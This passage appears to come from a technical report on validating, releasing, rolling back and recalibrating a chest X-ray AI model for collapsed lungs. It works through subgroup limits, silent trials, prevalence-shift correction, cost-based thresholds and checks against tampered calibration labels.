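The trusted set has to stay out of training because a model can reproduce the label of an image it has trained on without learning anything that helps with new patients. Even without training on a test set, developers can make its scores too optimistic by using it to choose between versions of the model. If they test ten equally good versions and chance shifts each score by about one percentage point, the version with the best score will look about 1.5 points better than it is.

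Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often a better validation score misleads developers, using tabular data rather than images. Under a rule that accepted every update that improved the score, 12.5–25.6% of the accepted updates were no better, or worse, on held-out data. This share was 38–64% among updates with validation gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% among those with gains of more than two points.

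Sunaryono's remedy is to choose an update using two-thirds of the data, test it on the remaining third, and repeat until each third has been used for testing. The update passes only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a fixed margin. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. Such a strict rule will also reject some real improvements, which matters more when the old model is getting worse quickly.

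Some developers have had versions refused. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a version that fell short of the limits set for its tests. The developer spent the next month enlarging the training set and changing the software. After such a refusal, the hospital group's testers would tell the engineers which limit the model missed but would not show them the test images.

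### What an average can hide

Suppose the trusted set contains 600 collapsed lungs, 450 in patients with a chest drain and 150 in patients without one.

| Version | Found, with drain | Found, without drain | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 420 of 450 (93%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 87.5% |
| New | 440 of 450 (98%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 88.3% |

The new version performs better on average but misses 15 more of the untreated patients the alarm is meant to detect. A release check should therefore set a separate limit on how many of these patients the system can miss.

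A published safety case contains a similar problem. Engineers use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to build a structured, evidence-based argument that a machine-learning component is safe enough for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 images that the developers had never used. The table shows three of the requirements.

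| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depends on a filter that rejects images unlike the training data. With the filter, the system met every requirement, but the filter also rejected real pedestrians. The test images showed a woman, a child and a male road worker, and nearly all the additional misses at close range were of the road worker. The filter raised the number of misses from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the road worker. The published counts imply that the system missed the road worker in at least 8% of the images that showed him within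 50 metres, which would exceed the 7% limit if the limit applied to each type of pedestrian separately.

Checking subgroup limits does not reveal a backdoor unless the trusted set happens to contain the trigger. A good test result is therefore never a reason to dismiss an unexplained finding from the label audit or the source records.

### The silent trial

Running the new version silently on current patients' X-rays can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After corrections, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities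 for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a British team used its silent trial to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety documents.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that there is no formal guidance on silent trials, so a hospital has to write its own pass criteria, preferably before it sees any results. In the London mammography trial, Kelly and colleagues wanted the system to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader did. After they raised the threshold, one service was just within this limit, while the other still exceeded it by about three points.

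The hospital group takes about 30,000 chest X-rays in four weeks. If the old and new versions of the model disagree on 2% of them, radiologists need to read only those 600 to find out which version is right more often, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. They also read a random sample, since both versions may miss the same collapsed lungs.

Silent trials are usually too short to test subgroups. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing their system with a human reader within five percentage points would take 150–200 cancers per subgroup, or about 10,000–15,000 examinations. Their trial found 73 cancers in total. The hospital group would have to rely on its trusted set to test subgroups, adding confirmed cases from patients without drains.

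### Limited release and rollback

Two of the group's hospitals use the new version for two weeks before the others do. During that time, software logs which model version produced each result, as it does on the hospital platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). If monitoring on that platform finds a breach, staff repeat the silent validation and roll the model back if the problem remains. When a model misses a collapsed lung, staff should roll it back first and then repeat the validation, because patients are at risk while staff investigate.

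Two people are needed to release a version of the model, but one person can withdraw it. Rollback must restore the old parameters, threshold and image-processing settings together, because nobody has tested the old model with the new threshold. Rollback doesn't correct the results of patients whom the faulty version has already cleared, so radiologists use the log to find their X-rays and read them again. If the old version doesn't work on a new scanner either, staff switch the model off for that scanner.

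### Recalibrating the scores

Calibration error measures how far a model's scores are from the observed frequencies. Software sorts the images into groups with similar scores and calculates

E = Σ (n_g / N) |o_g − s_g|

Here n_g is the number of images in group g, N is the total, s_g is the group's average score and o_g is the share of its images that show a collapsed lung. Suppose 980 of 1,000 X-rays have an average score of 1%, and 1% of them show a collapse. The other 20 have an average score of 90%, but only 70% of them show a collapse. The calibration error is then 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 percentage points, which is very low even though the model is badly overconfident about the patients it flags.

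The most popular correction is temperature scaling. Before a model reports a probability, it produces a raw number z, which can be negative or positive. Temperature scaling divides z by a single number T, the temperature:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

If z is 3, the uncorrected score (T = 1) is 95%. With T at 2, it falls to 82%. Software chooses the T that makes the scores best fit the labels of the calibration set. Ranking the patients by score gives the same order as before, so the AUROC doesn't change.

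Temperature scaling can't correct for a change in how common the disease is. Suppose 10% of patients had a collapsed lung when the group calibrated the model, and 2% do now. Of 1,000 earlier patients, 100 were ill and 900 were not. If a score of 50% was right, equal numbers of ill and other patients received it, say nine of each, or 9% of the ill patients and 1% of the others. Of 1,000 patients now, 20 are ill and 980 are not. If the X-rays of ill patients and of the others look the same as before, an average of 1.8 ill patients and 9.8 others receive that score. The true risk for a patient with that score is now 1.8 / 11.6, or about 15.5%.

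A score of 50% corresponds to z = 0, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, therefore add a second number b, which moves every score up or down:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z/T + b)))

In the example, T stays at 1, and b is the logarithm of the new odds of disease divided by the old odds, ln((2/98) / (10/90)), or about −1.69. This turns a predicted probability of 50% into 15.5%. Godau and colleagues tested the method on 30 medical image tasks, giving each class in the calibration set a weight that matched its new frequency. The method kept calibration error close to zero even when one class was ten times as common as the other, while temperature scaling alone did not. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same data, only one mentioned recalibration.

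The method needs only an estimate of the new disease rate, not new labelled images. But it fails if the images have changed as well. For example, a new trauma centre might bring in more patients with large, obvious collapses, so the X-rays of ill patients would look different from before. Someone has to check for such changes on new labelled cases.

### Setting the threshold

Once the scores are accurate, the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let C_m be the cost of a missed collapsed lung and C_f the cost of a false alarm. For a patient with risk p, staying silent costs p × C_m on average, and raising the alarm costs (1 − p) × C_f. The alarm is worthwhile when p is above

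C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If clinicians consider a miss as bad as 19 false alarms, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A different judgement would change the number of alarms even with the same model. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compared six studies and found that AI lowered the share of women recalled for further tests in some and raised it in others. The difference seemed to depend on the threshold and on how each programme settled disagreements, not on the algorithm.

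The 5% threshold applies to the corrected risk. After the fall from 10% to 2%, an uncorrected score of about 22% corresponds to a true risk of 5%. If the group left its alarm at an uncorrected score of 5%, it would flag patients whose true risk was as low as just under 1%.

### When the calibration labels are wrong

The hospital group recalibrates the model on 1,000 random X-rays, about 20 of which show a collapsed lung. If an attacker picks ten of those 20 at random and changes their labels to "normal", the recorded share of ill patients at every score falls to about half the true share. Patients with a true risk of 10% then appear to have a risk of 5%, and those with a true risk between 5% and 10% no longer set off the alarm. An audit of the training data would find nothing wrong, because the attacker changed only the recalibration labels.

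Tampering can also cause too many false alarms, which staff may begin to ignore. If someone labels 20 of the 980 normal X-rays as collapsed lungs, the alarm goes off at a true risk of about 3%. Honest mistakes do the same damage, and chance can too, because finding 20 cases in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The group should therefore combine several quarters' labels if the disease rate has been stable.

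Recalibration therefore needs supervision too, though it takes little time. In under an hour, radiologists can reread the 50 X-rays labelled "normal" that have the highest scores, which would probably reveal several of the ten changed labels. Testers then run the recalibrated model on the trusted set, whose labels are still correct because the set is separate. If the threshold has moved too far, sensitivity on this set will be lower. If a change control plan lets software adjust the threshold, the calibration labels should pass these checks first.

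### How many hours each position takes

The table estimates the human hours for one quarterly update under the three positions, assuming one minute per reading. The first two positions need 10,200 readings for 5,000 labels, because two radiologists read each image and a third settles the 4% on which they disagree. With machine labelling, radiologists label only a test set of 1,000. The other quantities are guesses: 1,200 images flagged by the audit, 600 disagreements in the silent trial, three reviewers who spend eight hours each, 200 hours to write the rules for automatic updates, and 600 random checks after release.

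| Task | People approve every update | Automatic updates within limits | Machine labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 170 | 170 | 34 |
| Images flagged by the audit | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Disagreements in the silent trial | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Review and approval | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing the rules, spread over eight updates | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Random checks after release | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total hours | 234 | 225 | 44 |

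Reading all 100,000 images once would take about 1,670 hours, so even the most cautious position leaves most of them unchecked. Automatic release saves days of waiting but hardly any work, because labelling takes most of the time. It would save more work if updates were more frequent. If the group updated the model every month with the same number of labels per quarter, the total would rise to 302 hours with human approval but stay at 225 with automatic release.

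Machine labelling saves far more time, and the group could keep most of that saving without giving up human approval. If it used machine labels but kept the audit, the silent trial and the review, it would need about 98 hours, provided the audit did not flag many more images.
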